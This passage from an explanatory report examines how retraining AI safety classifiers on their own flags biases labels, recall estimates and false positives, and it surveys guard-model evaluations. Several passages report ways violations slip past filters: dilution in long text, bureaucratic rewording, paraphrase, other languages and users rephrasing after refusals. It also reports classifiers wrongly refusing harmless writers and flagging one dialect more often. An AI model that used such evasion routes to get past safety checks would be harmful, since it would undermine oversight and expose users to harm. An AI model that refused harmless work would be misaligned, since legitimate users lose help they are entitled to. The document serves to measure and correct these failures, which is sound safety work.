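the probability that a conversation with text *x* breaks the rules, for any text that users might send. But if reviewers label only flagged conversations, the data directly reveal only

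P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*, *F* = 1),

the same probability among flagged conversations. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) defines selection bias as a difference between the labelled cases and the whole population in how features and true labels are distributed. Flagging always creates such a difference, since about 14% of the flagged conversations in the example are violating, against 0.1% of all conversations. Whether this makes the new classifier worse is a separate question.

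Machine learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, after a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, *The Selective Labels Problem*, which uses bail as its example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that person, so past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can study.

An AI company can find missed violations by having reviewers read unflagged conversations, whereas a court can't find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The obstacles are privacy and the amount of work, since a reviewer in the example would have to read nearly 5,000 unflagged conversations for each violation found.

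Judges disagree about which defendants to jail, and researchers can use this. Lenient judges release some of the defendants whom strict judges would jail, which shows how such people behave. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method relies on these disagreements, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018). A single classifier with a fixed threshold treats the same text the same way every time, so it produces no such disagreements to learn from.

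### When missing labels do little harm

If the flag depends only on the text, two conversations with identical text always get the same result, so the flag adds no information about the true label beyond what the text provides. For any text that the old classifier flags, the two probabilities above are therefore equal, and reviewers' labels are as informative as they would be in a random sample.

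A training set built from past flags has no labels for text that the old classifier never flags. Statistical corrections for selection usually assume overlap, meaning that every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. A fixed threshold breaks this assumption because text that scores below it has no chance of being labeled.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact results by assuming that there is overlap and that selection depended only on recorded information. If decision-makers may have used unrecorded information, it derives only ranges, which can be very wide when there is no overlap. In the example, if the developer knew nothing about the 994,205 unflagged conversations, the number of violations could be anywhere from 800 to 995,005, so recall could be anywhere from 0.08% to 100%.

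The new classifier therefore has to extrapolate, which sometimes works well. For example, an old filter might flag every conversation containing the word "virus", and reviewers might label some of these as requests for malware and others as biology homework. The word appears in all of them, so the new classifier has to use other clues to tell the two apart. A good language model might learn what a request for malware looks like and recognise one that never mentions a virus.

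A classifier trained on flagged text can generally learn the true boundary between violations and acceptable text if the same features mark violations above and below the flagging threshold and the model is flexible enough to represent them. Nobody can confirm from the flagged data that this has happened. The model's confidence scores don't solve the problem either, because nobody can check them on unflagged conversations without labels.

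A small model may be unable to represent two very different forms of violation accurately at once. Training then favours the form that is more common in the data, and flagging has changed how common each form is there.

Reviewers can add another bias if they choose which chats to label using information that the classifier doesn't have. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question about a poison. One hundred of them have broken the rules before, and 50 of those mean harm. Only ten of the other 900 mean harm, so the question is a violation 6% of the time. If reviewers label only the chats of the 100 people with a record, the classifier learns that the question is a violation half the time. Collecting more labels in the same way wouldn't help. The developer could correct for the selection if the training data included each user's record, but a classifier that reads only the text has no access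 to that record.

### Two forms of violation

Suppose the 1,000 violations in the example take two forms. The old classifier catches 95% of the first form, which resembles its training data. It catches only 20% of the second, which differs from that data, perhaps because it uses another language or a new disguise.

| | Violations | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiar form | 800 | 760 | 40 |
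| Unfamiliar form | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |

The unfamiliar form makes up 20% of all violations and 80% of the missed ones, but only 5% of the violations in the flagged data. If the developer trains on the flagged data without adjusting them, the unfamiliar form's share of the violations will be a quarter of what it would be in a random sample.

Testing the old classifier on the flagged data also doesn't reveal the problem. Reviewers find 800 violations there, and the classifier flagged all 800, so its recall appears to be 100% when it is really 80%. The false positive rate, by contrast, looks worse than it is. Every harmless conversation in the data was flagged, so the rate appears to be 100% when it is really 0.5%. Only the precision estimate, about 14%, is correct.

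Medical researchers call this verification bias, and Begg and Greenes proposed a correction for it in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* uses prostate cancer screening as an example. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood test exceeds some threshold, so they learn little about how many men below it have cancer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same two distortions, overestimates of recall and of false positives. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that precision is unaffected only if the test result alone determines who gets checked. If reviewers use the user's history to choose which flags to examine, the measured precision may be wrong too.

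The mistake is easy to make. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found verification bias in 54% of them. In an earlier review of 145 studies, Greenes and Begg found that 26% had it without their authors recognising it.

It can also lead a developer to reject a better classifier. Suppose a new classifier catches 90% of each form, whether or not the old one flagged them. It would find 900 violations instead of 800. On a test set made from the old flags, however, its recall would be 90%, while the old classifier's would be 100%, which no new classifier can beat.

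One of OpenAI's quality checks had a related gap. Markov and colleagues estimated how many violations the annotators had overlooked by auditing samples that their model scored above 50%, which can't reveal violations that both the annotators and the model missed. Their stream of randomly selected samples gave them some chance of finding those violations, but a company that labels only flagged conversations doesn't have that chance.

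### Leave the rest out, or count it as harmless?

A developer can leave the unflagged conversations out of the training set or count them all as harmless.

Leaving them out gives a training set of 5,795 conversations. If the reviewers make no mistakes, every label is correct, including those on the 40 unfamiliar violations. Forty examples can be useful, since Sangfor generates thousands of training examples from as few as 30. But the 40 that the old classifier caught are probably the ones most like familiar violations, so they may not represent the other 160 well. The only harmless chats in the training set are ones the old classifier flagged, so the developer would have to get ordinary ones from somewhere else or hope that the new classifier handles them correctly without training on them.

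Counting every unflagged conversation as harmless adds many ordinary chats to the training set, and 99.98% of the added labels are correct. But 80% of the unfamiliar violations are labelled harmless, compared with 5% of the familiar ones. A classifier that reproduced these labels would give an unfamiliar violation an 80% chance of being harmless. Careful reviewers can't prevent this because they never see the 160 mislabelled conversations.

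Researchers study this method under the name positive-unlabelled learning, in which some positive cases have labels and everything else has none. *PU classification under Non-SCAR* (2026) gives the example of fraud, where the unlabelled transactions include frauds that nobody has discovered. If *e*(*x*) is the chance that a violation with text *x* is caught and correctly labelled, then

P(labelled violating | *x*) = *e*(*x*) × P(violating | *x*).

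Treating every unlabelled conversation as harmless teaches the classifier to predict the probability that a conversation was flagged, but the developer wants the probability that it is a violation. This is easy to fix if *e*(*x*), the chance that a violation gets flagged, is the same for all violations. The scores are then all too low by the same factor, so they still rank conversations correctly, and dividing by *e* recovers the true probabilities. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey, notes that most methods in the field assume that *e* is constant.

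Dividing by the average *e* of 0.8 doesn't correct the scores here, because *e* is 0.95 for the familiar form and 0.2 for the unfamiliar one. Suppose a text is certainly a violation, so its true probability is 1. The classifier learns to score it 0.95 if it has the familiar form and 0.2 if it has the unfamiliar one. Dividing these scores by 0.8 gives 1.19, which is impossible for a probability, and 0.25, which is still far too low.

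For the unfamiliar form, leaving out the unflagged conversations is clearly better, because 40 correct labels are more useful than the same 40 with 160 wrong ones. The wrong labels may do less damage than you would expect from their number if the new classifier is a capable language model that recognises the unfamiliar violations from their similarity to familiar ones. Even then, training penalises the model when it correctly identifies one of the 160 mislabelled violations.

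### The cost of learning only from flags

A classifier that learns only from its own flags also faces a problem that Helmbold, Littlestone and Long described in the 1990s and called "apple tasting". A learner is given apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each one. Tasting reveals whether an apple was good, but the learner gets no information about the apples it discards. Similarly, reviewing a flagged conversation shows whether the flag was correct, but the classifier gets no such feedback on the conversations it doesn't flag.

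This one-sided feedback makes misses harder to correct than false alarms. Review exposes a false alarm, so the learner can avoid repeating it, but a miss is never reviewed and can be repeated indefinitely. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple case in which exactly one item out of infinitely many is positive. A learner that is given the right answer every time needs to make only one mistake. If it gets feedback only on the items it marks as positive, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square root of the number of rounds, even for the best possible learner. If exactly one item is negative instead, one mistake is enough even with this limited feedback, because marking that item as positive reveals the error.

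Helmbold and colleagues also found a limit on how much the missing feedback has to cost. Suppose a learner that always hears the right answer would make at most *M*₊ false positives and *M*₋ false negatives over *T* conversations. With feedback only on flags, a learner can keep its expected number of mistakes to

*M*₊ + 2√(*T* *M*₋).

The learner can find its misses by flagging a random share *p* of the conversations it would otherwise let through. Over *T* conversations, these checks add at most *pT* false positives. Each kind of miss happens about 1/*p* times before a random check catches it, so a learner that needs to correct *M*₋ kinds makes about *M*₋/*p* misses in total. The sum of *pT* and *M*₋/*p* is smallest when *p* = √(*M*₋/*T*), which makes each term √(*T* *M*₋).

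With *T* at 1,000,000, *M*₊ at 100 and *M*₋ at 10, a learner with full feedback would make at most 110 mistakes. One-sided feedback raises the limit to about 6,400, and the learner has to check about one in every 316 conversations it would have let through. More recently, *Deterministic Apple Tasting* showed that a learner can succeed without choosing at random.

These bounds don't predict the error rate of a real safety classifier. They assume that one fixed rule fits every label, that the learner updates after each reviewed conversation and that a miss counts as much as a false alarm. But misses can persist in real classifiers for the same reason. A company that reviews only flagged conversations gets no direct evidence of what its flags leave out.

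### What language-model filters miss

Public tests suggest that real misses cluster by language, length and style, as in the two-form example. Most of these tests cover open safety classifiers, often called guard models, and companies publish little about what their own classifiers miss. The tests also don't involve retraining on flags, but they provide evidence about whether misses are random, which is required for flagged violations to be a fair sample.

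Markov and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that only about 5% of their training samples were in languages other than English, and that they hadn't rigorously evaluated their classifier on those languages. Newer models still have trouble. *SingGuard* (2026) compares guard models on harmful prompts in many languages and finds that several reach high precision in languages other than English by flagging too few prompts, so their recall drops sharply. A company that reviewed only the flags would see the high precision but not the harmful prompts the model missed.

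The gap between English and other languages isn't inevitable. *AprielGuard* (Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues, 2025) reports that its guard model did about as well in seven of eight other languages or regional variants as in English, and slightly worse in Japanese. But the non-English tests were machine translations, which may be easier to recognise than what native speakers would write.

The evidence on length is stronger. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) inserted short harmful and harmless passages into neutral text from Wikipedia and tested 15 versions of guard models. As the length rose from about 250 words to about 32,000, the share of harmful texts the models caught fell by 50 percentage points on average, while the share of harmless texts they correctly passed fell by only about one point. Llama Guard 3 went from catching 66% of the harmful texts to 15%.

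Most of the decline came from diluting the harmful passage with other text. When the researchers filled the whole text with copies of the passage, average recall fell only from 85% to 68%. When the passage was less than half a percent of the text, the models caught about a third of cases. Real conversations aren't padded with encyclopedia articles, so the size of the effect may differ in practice. Chen and colleagues also note that developers train guard models almost entirely on short text. A training set made from such models' flags would probably repeat this imbalance, since they tend to miss violations in long text.

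OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that content the company should have blocked sometimes got through, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe it was. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announces updates for cases where risk emerges only gradually. Such conversations may contain no single message that would raise a flag.

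Unfamiliar formats cause large drops too. Kasundra and colleagues tested guard models on public safety benchmarks and on simulated workflows in which AI agents plan tasks and use tools. For the results in the table, the models gave their verdicts directly, except for gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons first.

| | Recall, public tests | Recall, agent workflows | Precision, public tests | Precision, agent workflows |
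|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 | 68% | 23% | 94% | 86% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 90% | 28% | 85% | 98% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 94% | 25% | 83% | 96% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 86% | 46% | 85% | 97% |
| AprielGuard | 89% | 77% | 87% | 98% |

For three of the four rival models, precision rose while recall fell by at least 40 points. AprielGuard's makers designed the workflow test and trained their model on similar material, so its lead is unsurprising. Some of the workflows were also very long, which may explain part of the drop in recall. Two other versions of Granite Guardian failed differently, catching about 85% of the harmful workflows but also flagging most of the harmless ones.

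Changing a request's style can have a similar effect even if its intent stays the same. In Zhao, Chen and colleagues' *BabelSafe* (2026), a language model wrote plain requests that broke rules drawn from AI regulations in 13 language settings, then rewrote them as professional or bureaucratic enquiries with the same intent. Ten of the 11 existing guard models caught a smaller share of the rewritten requests. Qwen3Guard's largest version caught 44% of the plain requests but only 4% of the rewritten ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which received the relevant rule with each request, fell only from 94% to 72%. Most of these models had never trained on the rules, which partly explains the low scores but not the drop between two versions of the same request.

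Older commercial classifiers had the same weakness. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, had a language model paraphrase online comments and found that many of the classifiers' verdicts changed from unsafe to safe. A manual check of 300 harmful comments found that paraphrasing had made only 35 of them harmless.

A new subject may be less of a problem than a new style. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a classifier trained without examples of four kinds of harm. It recognised three of them about as well as a version trained with those examples, but its accuracy on the fourth, copyright violations, fell to 62%. All the prompts came from WildGuard's dataset, so the classifier had already seen many written in a similar style. A classifier trained on a company's past flags may therefore recognise a new kind of harm if people ask about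 it in familiar ways, but it may still miss a known harm in an unfamiliar format.

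## Do a classifier's errors grow when it is retrained on its own flags?

Retraining a classifier on its own flags can make its errors grow, shrink or disappear. To see why, consider a simplified case in which the new classifier can't distinguish the chats within a group, such as violations of an unfamiliar form. It flags every chat in the group if more than half of the group's training labels are "violating", and none otherwise.

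### Two errors after one retraining

The old classifier caught 40 of the 200 violations that took the unfamiliar form. If the developer counts unflagged conversations as harmless, only 20% of these violations are labeled "violating". The new classifier therefore flags none of them, and its recall for the unfamiliar form falls from 20% to zero. Reviewers then have no flags in this group to confirm, so later versions are even less likely to recover.

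Meanwhile, recall for the familiar form rises from 95% to 100%, because 95% of its labels are "violating". The classifier still catches 800 of the 1,000 violations, so overall recall stays at 80%. Even a perfect measurement of overall recall would not show a developer that anyone using the unfamiliar form can now evade the classifier every time.

If the unflagged conversations are instead left out of the training set, the group's 40 remaining labels are all "violating", so the new classifier flags the whole group.

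Whether false alarms grow after retraining depends on how often reviewers wrongly confirm flags. Suppose crime novelists write 1,000 harmless chats about poisons and alibis, and the old classifier flags 600 of them. If reviewers wrongly confirm 90% of these flags, 540 of the 1,000 chats get the label "violating". This is more than half, so the next classifier flags all 1,000. If reviewers wrongly confirm only 10%, 60 chats get the label and the next classifier flags none.

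Let *q* be the share of the group that the classifier flags and *c* the share of those flags that reviewers wrongly confirm. The share of the group labelled "violating" is then *qc*, and the next classifier flags everyone if

*qc* > 1/2.

With *q* at 60%, the error spreads only if *c* is above 83%. Once the classifier flags every novelist, *q* is 100%, and the error persists if *c* is above 50%. Suppose the company then trains its reviewers better, so that they wrongly confirm 60% of the flags instead of 90%. Earlier, this would have prevented the error from spreading, but it can't reverse the error now because 60% is still above 50%.

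Leaving out the unflagged chats helps the classifier catch unfamiliar violations, but it also makes false alarms about novelists more likely to persist, because the developer loses the 400 novelists' chats that would have counted as harmless. Any *c* above 50% is then enough for the error to spread in the first round.

In both cases the error grows because the labels depend on the flags. The 160 missed violations count as harmless only because the old classifier didn't flag them. Reviewers may confirm the novelists' flags because they trust the classifier, in which case its wrong flags become wrong labels. If the reviewers would have given the same verdicts without a flag, perhaps because they think the policy bans all talk of poison, the labels are still wrong, but the loop didn't cause the error. The company would get the same error from a random sample of novelists' chats.

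Real classifiers change more gradually than this simplified rule suggests. They produce scores, and a developer who sets the threshold well below one half may still flag a group in which only 20% of labels are "violating". Classifiers can also usually tell some members of a group apart. The rule therefore exaggerates how fast errors grow, but experiments with repeated retraining have found similar patterns.

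### False alarms that become labels

The closest parallel to the novelists comes from medicine. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) simulates a model that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will die within 48 hours. If the model wrongly predicts death, doctors may move the patient to palliative care, and the patient may die as a result. The hospital's records then make the prediction look correct.

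The researchers used about 31,000 real patient records. They trained the model on data from 1996 to 1998 and updated it every year from 1999 to 2019. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death, they changed the patient's recorded outcome to death with probability *p*, which plays the same role as *c* in the novelists' example. In most of their experiments *p* was 1, so every false alarm became a wrong label.

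The model got worse over time, and did so faster when its false positive rate was higher. The threshold with the best initial F1 had a false positive rate of 19%. A stricter threshold with a false positive rate of 9% had a lower F1 at first but generally produced a better model from 2002 onwards.

Correcting labels worked better than lowering the false positive rate. Adam and colleagues compared a model with a 20% false positive rate, half of whose errors were corrected at random, to one with a 10% rate and no corrections. Both added about the same number of wrong labels at the first update, but the model with corrections deteriorated much less. A stricter threshold removes only the errors closest to the threshold, while random corrections also remove some of the errors the model is most confident about. This suggests that carefully reviewing a safety classifier's flags may help more than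 having it flag less.

Larger neural networks deteriorated more than smaller ones when the false positive rate was 20%, because they were better at learning the wrong labels. Standard techniques against overfitting substantially reduced the damage, and keeping old data also helped. In a separate test on income data, frequent updates did extra harm only when newer examples replaced the original ones.

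The researchers also tried to find the wrong labels automatically, but on a set of credit records, none of their methods did better than chance. The most effective remedy on the hospital data was to leave out of the update every case that the model had predicted as positive. A company that did the same with a safety classifier would train on none of its flagged conversations.

That remedy is probably too drastic for a chat filter, because a flag doesn't change what the user wrote. A careful reviewer can still see that a novelist's chat is harmless, whereas nobody can learn whether a patient would have survived with different care. The simulation recorded every death that the model failed to predict, so it didn't test what happens when misses stay hidden. Its models were also small networks trained on 48 features, far simpler than a language model.

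The warning about testing applies more directly to safety classifiers. If wrong labels also enter the test data, a deteriorating model can appear to improve. Hospitals often test a model silently before showing doctors its predictions, much as Cunningham and colleagues ran their classifier on live traffic without acting on its flags. Adam and colleagues point out that a silent trial can't detect this feedback loop, because the predictions don't yet influence anyone.

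*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier simulation study by the same group, shows that the growth in errors depends heavily on how much doctors trust the model. When doctors always adopted the model's prediction, the false positive rate grew uncontrollably with the number of updates.

### Correct labels can still mislead

A feedback loop can arise even if every label is correct. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) studies software that sends police to places where they have found crime before. In its basic model, one officer covers two areas, and an urn contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour to the urn.

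Let *x* be the share of red balls, and let *a* and *b* be the chances of finding a crime on a visit to A and B. The probability that the next new ball is red is

*xa* / (*xa* + (1 − *x*)*b*).

Suppose the urn starts half red, with crime rates of 10% in area A and 11% in area B. The next new ball is red with probability 47.6%, slightly less than the current share of 50%. This probability stays below the share of red balls as that share falls, so in the long run the officer goes only to area B, although dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send 52% of them there. If the two crime rates are equal, the urn settles at a random share that depends on the balls it started with, so patrols can remain uneven even though the areas are alike.

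Ensign and colleagues then used estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California. In their simulation, all patrols ended up in a neighbourhood that should have received 56.7% of them. Reports from residents reduced the error, because people can report crime regardless of where the police are. If these reports have the same weight as crimes found by police, and residents report crime at its true rate, the researchers' equations give a final share of about 60%, which reduces the error from 43 percentage points to about three.

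Unlike a police officer, a classifier can score every conversation, so checking one group doesn't stop it from checking another. Human reviewers are more like the officer because their time is limited. If a company assigned reviewers to languages or topics according to how many violations they had found there before, it could neglect some of them more and more, even if every verdict was correct. To avoid this, both the company's choice of which chats to label and the labels themselves have to be partly independent of past flags. User reports could help, as residents' reports do in policing, though they will be rare.

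### When do errors stay bounded?

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, derived a condition under which errors stop growing. In each round of their model, the training set gains *m* examples with labels from people and *k* examples with labels from the current classifier. A training method is "consistently calibrated" if the resulting classifier gives each label about as often as its training data do. If the two rates differ by at most *δ*, the classifier's rate can never drift from the original human rate by more than

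((*m* + *k*) / *m*) × *δ*.

The drift stays small if *δ* is small and people supply a good share of the labels. However many rounds follow, the limit is 2*δ* if people supply half the new labels and 20*δ* if they supply one in 20.

The simplified rule at the start of this section is badly calibrated. When 54% of novelists' chats are labeled "violating", it flags all of them, which is 46 points too many. Taori and Hashimoto give a similar example with photos of female health workers. Two-thirds are nurses and one-third are doctors, but nothing visible tells them apart. A classifier that always picks the more likely label calls everyone a nurse, so the next training set contains too many nurses. A classifier that labels a random two-thirds as nurses gets many individuals wrong but keeps the overall ratio stable.

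The researchers tested their theory in two image tasks. In one, half the pictures showed dogs. Even when the classifier supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of pictures it identified as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds of retraining, and its accuracy improved because it had more data. The other task was to label people in photos of activities such as cooking. In the activities the researchers selected, about 70% of the people in the training data were labelled female, but the first classifier labelled 90% of people female. After 16 rounds, this share had risen to 97%. When people supplied half the new labels, it still reached 95%.

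The formula's *m* human labels must come from ordinary traffic chosen without regard to the classifier's output. A company that labels only flagged chats has no such labels, so *m* is zero and the formula gives no limit. However, the company's reviewers can reject the classifier's labels, whereas no one checked the *k* examples that Taori and Hashimoto's classifier labelled. The company can also train on the classifier's scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, which can preserve some of the uncertainty that a threshold removes.

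### Do reviewers defer to the classifier?

People often adopt a machine's suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks. Workers who saw a language model's suggested labels moved strongly towards them, and became more confident but no faster. When the researchers tested the model against these labels, its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, was up to 0.56 higher for some labels than when they tested it against labels from unaided workers.

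Professional reviewers may be less prone to automation bias, meaning too much trust in a machine's advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers with little stake in the task. The three that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias, and the four that found none also used experts on tasks from their own field. However, *Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research in which content moderators relied too heavily on algorithmic suggestions.

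In the novelists' example, reviewers would have to confirm more than 83% of the false flags for the error to spread. Reviewers who know that about six flags in seven are wrong have good reason to be sceptical and confirm fewer. They could also become too sceptical and dismiss real violations, which would then enter the training set labelled harmless.

One precaution is to have reviewers judge each chat before they see the classifier's output. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling in several languages, showed annotators the model's output only after they had made their own judgement. Adam and colleagues similarly suggest recording doctors' opinions before and after they see a prediction, for a random fraction of patients. If reviewers see only flagged chats, they know the classifier flagged each one even when its score is hidden, so the company would also have to mix in some unflagged chats.

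### Models that label for other models

A classifier trained on a language model's labels can learn that model's errors, even without human reviewers deferring to a model. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes small safety classifiers trained on labels from Llama Guard 3. The developers chose Llama Guard 3 because it did best among the candidates on a separately labelled test, but its F1 averaged only 0.517 across categories, and it flagged 6.8% of the benign texts. At that rate, it would label about 68,000 of the 999,000 harmless conversations in the running example as violating. The developers did not use Llama Guard 3 to label the test set, because the scores would have measured agreement with it instead of accuracy.

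A teacher can also improve on the labels it replaces. *Protect* (2025), which describes a set of safety classifiers for businesses, used a model to relabel the training data. The model changed about 21% of the original labels, mostly by correcting false positives. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) credits a similar step with filtering out noisy labels, although the average gains were only about 0.5 to 1.1 points.

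Rare errors may take longer to appear. *ErrOPD* (2026) studied a training method called on-policy distillation, in which a teacher guides a student model on the student's own outputs. The tasks included mathematics and database queries but not safety classification. The researchers warn that the method can delay a rare teacher error without preventing it, so a check early in training could miss it.

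These studies provide evidence about inherited errors but don't test a feedback loop, in which the student would label data for its own successor. Zheng and colleagues trained a classifier on flags from OpenAI's moderation service and also stopped after one generation.

### Users who reword or leave

Users' reactions to past flags can also change the training data. Someone who sees a refusal may rephrase the request until it gets through. If the developer counts unflagged chats as harmless, the version that gets through enters the training set labeled harmless, whether or not the user meant harm.

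*Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) analyses a similar process, with college admissions as one example. Applicants adapt to last year's classifier, which then labels most of the data for its own retraining. In the paper's model, the share of applicants the classifier accepts rises every round, and if there are few enough human labels, it eventually accepts everyone. In several experiments, acceptance approached 100% when there was one human label for every 20 from the classifier.

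For a safety classifier, accepting everyone would mean flagging nobody. But Xie and Zhang assume that people know how the classifier decides and that their changes actually make them better qualified, whereas a disguised request for malware is as harmful as a plain one. In their theory, acceptances increase because the classifier generously labels people who have adapted to it. The same could happen with disguised requests, though the theory doesn't cover them.

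A classifier can also lose training examples by preventing what it detects. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020), Liley, Emerson and colleagues studied models whose predictions lead people to prevent the predicted outcome. They showed that when such a model is repeatedly updated, its scores can settle at values that predict their own effect, or alternate between two values. A chat filter might alternate if it blocked a scam so well that scammers gave up. A successor trained only on recent data would have few examples of the scam and might stop recognising it, and the scammers could then return.

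Harmless users may leave too. If novelists get tired of refusals and switch to another chatbot, the company loses the conversations that could have corrected the classifier. Its false positive rate might appear to fall, because there would be fewer novelists left to flag.

### Who gets the false alarms?

Errors can be unfair even if they don't grow. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them. They trained classifiers on two widely used sets of tweets and estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The table gives the share of inoffensive tweets that each classifier wrongly labelled.

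| Training data and wrong label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---:|---:|
| About 25,000 tweets, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| About 100,000 tweets, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The real disparity could be larger, because these figures treat the annotators' labels as correct. In a separate experiment with 1,351 tweets, Sap and colleagues told some annotators the likely dialect of each tweet and asked them to consider it. These annotators gave tweets in African American English an average rating of 0.44 for whether they could offend anyone, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 from annotators who weren't told the dialect. So some of the original labels probably reflected unfamiliarity with the dialect. About three-quarters of the annotators in this experiment were white.

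The problem extends beyond those two datasets. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found that all of the classifiers tended to label tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates.

The way the tweets were selected may have contributed. Those in the smaller dataset in the table came from searching Twitter for terms from a database of hate speech, so they are in effect the flags of a crude keyword filter. Annotators labelled 83% of them as offensive or hateful. If a dialect shares many words with such a list, a training set built this way will contain few ordinary examples of it. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) makes the related point that a model may learn and amplify a false link between dialect and abuse even when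 the labels are perfect.

Raters' beliefs also matter. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs than to other raters' ratings.

Changing who labels the data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) trained 30 classifiers on ratings of Wikipedia comments, ten on men's, ten on women's and ten on a mix of both. On average, women rated comments as slightly less toxic than men did, and they agreed with each other less. The classifiers trained on men's ratings caught 46% of the comments that men considered toxic and 42% of those that women did. Those trained on women's ratings caught 47% and 43%, almost the same gap. Women's lower agreement may have made their judgements harder to predict. The classifiers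 trained on both caught more than either of the others on every test.

Commercial classifiers also flag comments about some groups more often than comments about others. Achara and Chhabra tested services from OpenAI, Google, Clarifai and Perspective on comments about people of different genders, ethnicities, sexual orientations and disabilities. For each service, they measured how much the share of comments flagged as unsafe varied between groups. The differences were largest for sexual orientation, and OpenAI's service had the largest overall. Google's service had very small differences, but it flagged more comments as unsafe than the others.

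This measure can't show how much of a difference is error, since comments about one group may be more hateful than those about another. Achara and Chhabra partly addressed this by comparing comments with a similar attitude towards the group, and OpenAI's service still had the largest differences. The audit covers comments *about* groups, so it doesn't show whether members of those groups are flagged more often in their own chats.

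Newer guard models still have different error rates in different languages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in 11 languages. The tests used harmless statements that resemble hate speech, such as quotations that criticise it, and hateful statements without slurs or insults. The table shows some of the results for two guard models.

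| | Harmless flagged, Qwen3Guard 8B | Hateful missed, Qwen3Guard 8B | Harmless flagged, PolyGuard | Hateful missed, PolyGuard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 64% | 4% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

The models flag harmless statements least often in Hindi, partly because they recognise so little Hindi, whether hateful or harmless. Their low false positive rate therefore doesn't show that they treat Hindi speakers best. In Hindi, they ranked hateful statements above harmless ones at a rate close to chance, and a larger model did no better. Averaged over nine languages, the chance of ranking a hateful statement above a harmless one rose from 65% for the smallest Qwen3Guard to 81% for the 8-billion-parameter version, but in Hindi it stayed at 54%.

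The false positive rates in this test are much higher than they would be in ordinary traffic, because the harmless statements were chosen to be difficult. The guard models were also built to judge requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that builds moderation systems.

### Does retraining make the inequality worse?

The evidence that classifiers make unequal errors is much stronger than the evidence that retraining increases the inequality. The audits above test each classifier at one point in time, so they can't show whether a gap is growing.

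A large gap doesn't even determine whether the error will grow or shrink. Suppose reviewers confirmed every false flag on the inoffensive tweets in African American English, and the developer labeled the unflagged ones harmless. About 46% of these tweets would be labeled "violating", so under the simplified rule the next classifier would flag none of them. If the original false-flag rate had been 51%, the next classifier would have flagged all of them. If the developer had left the unflagged tweets out of the training data, it would have flagged all the inoffensive tweets at either rate.

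Some groups may still be more at risk. A company may have few reviewers who know a particular dialect or language well, and the others may rely more on the classifier's verdict. If this happens most in the languages where the classifier is weakest, its errors there will be the hardest to correct. Sap and colleagues showed that context can change annotators' verdicts, but they didn't test whether annotators without that context defer more to a machine.

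Taori and Hashimoto's photo experiment is the most direct evidence here of a group bias growing over repeated retraining. The bias grew in both directions, as predictions also became more male for activities where men were already the majority. But the first classifier had already raised the female share from about 70% to 90% before any feedback, and the next 16 rounds added only seven points. A company that finds unequal false positives should therefore check its original training data and labels before attributing them to retraining.

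## How can the bias be measured and corrected?

The missing violations and the feedback loop both occur because companies use flags to choose which conversations to label. A company can get labels that don't depend on flags by also labelling a random sample of conversations.

Measuring precision requires labeling only a sample of flagged conversations. Meta's *Precision* explains that the company estimates precision for Facebook and Instagram by having people label samples of the content it has acted on. In the example of a million conversations, reading 1,000 of the 5,795 flagged ones would be enough to estimate the 14% precision to within about two percentage points. But recall can't be measured from a sample of flagged conversations.

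### Random audits and the price of rarity

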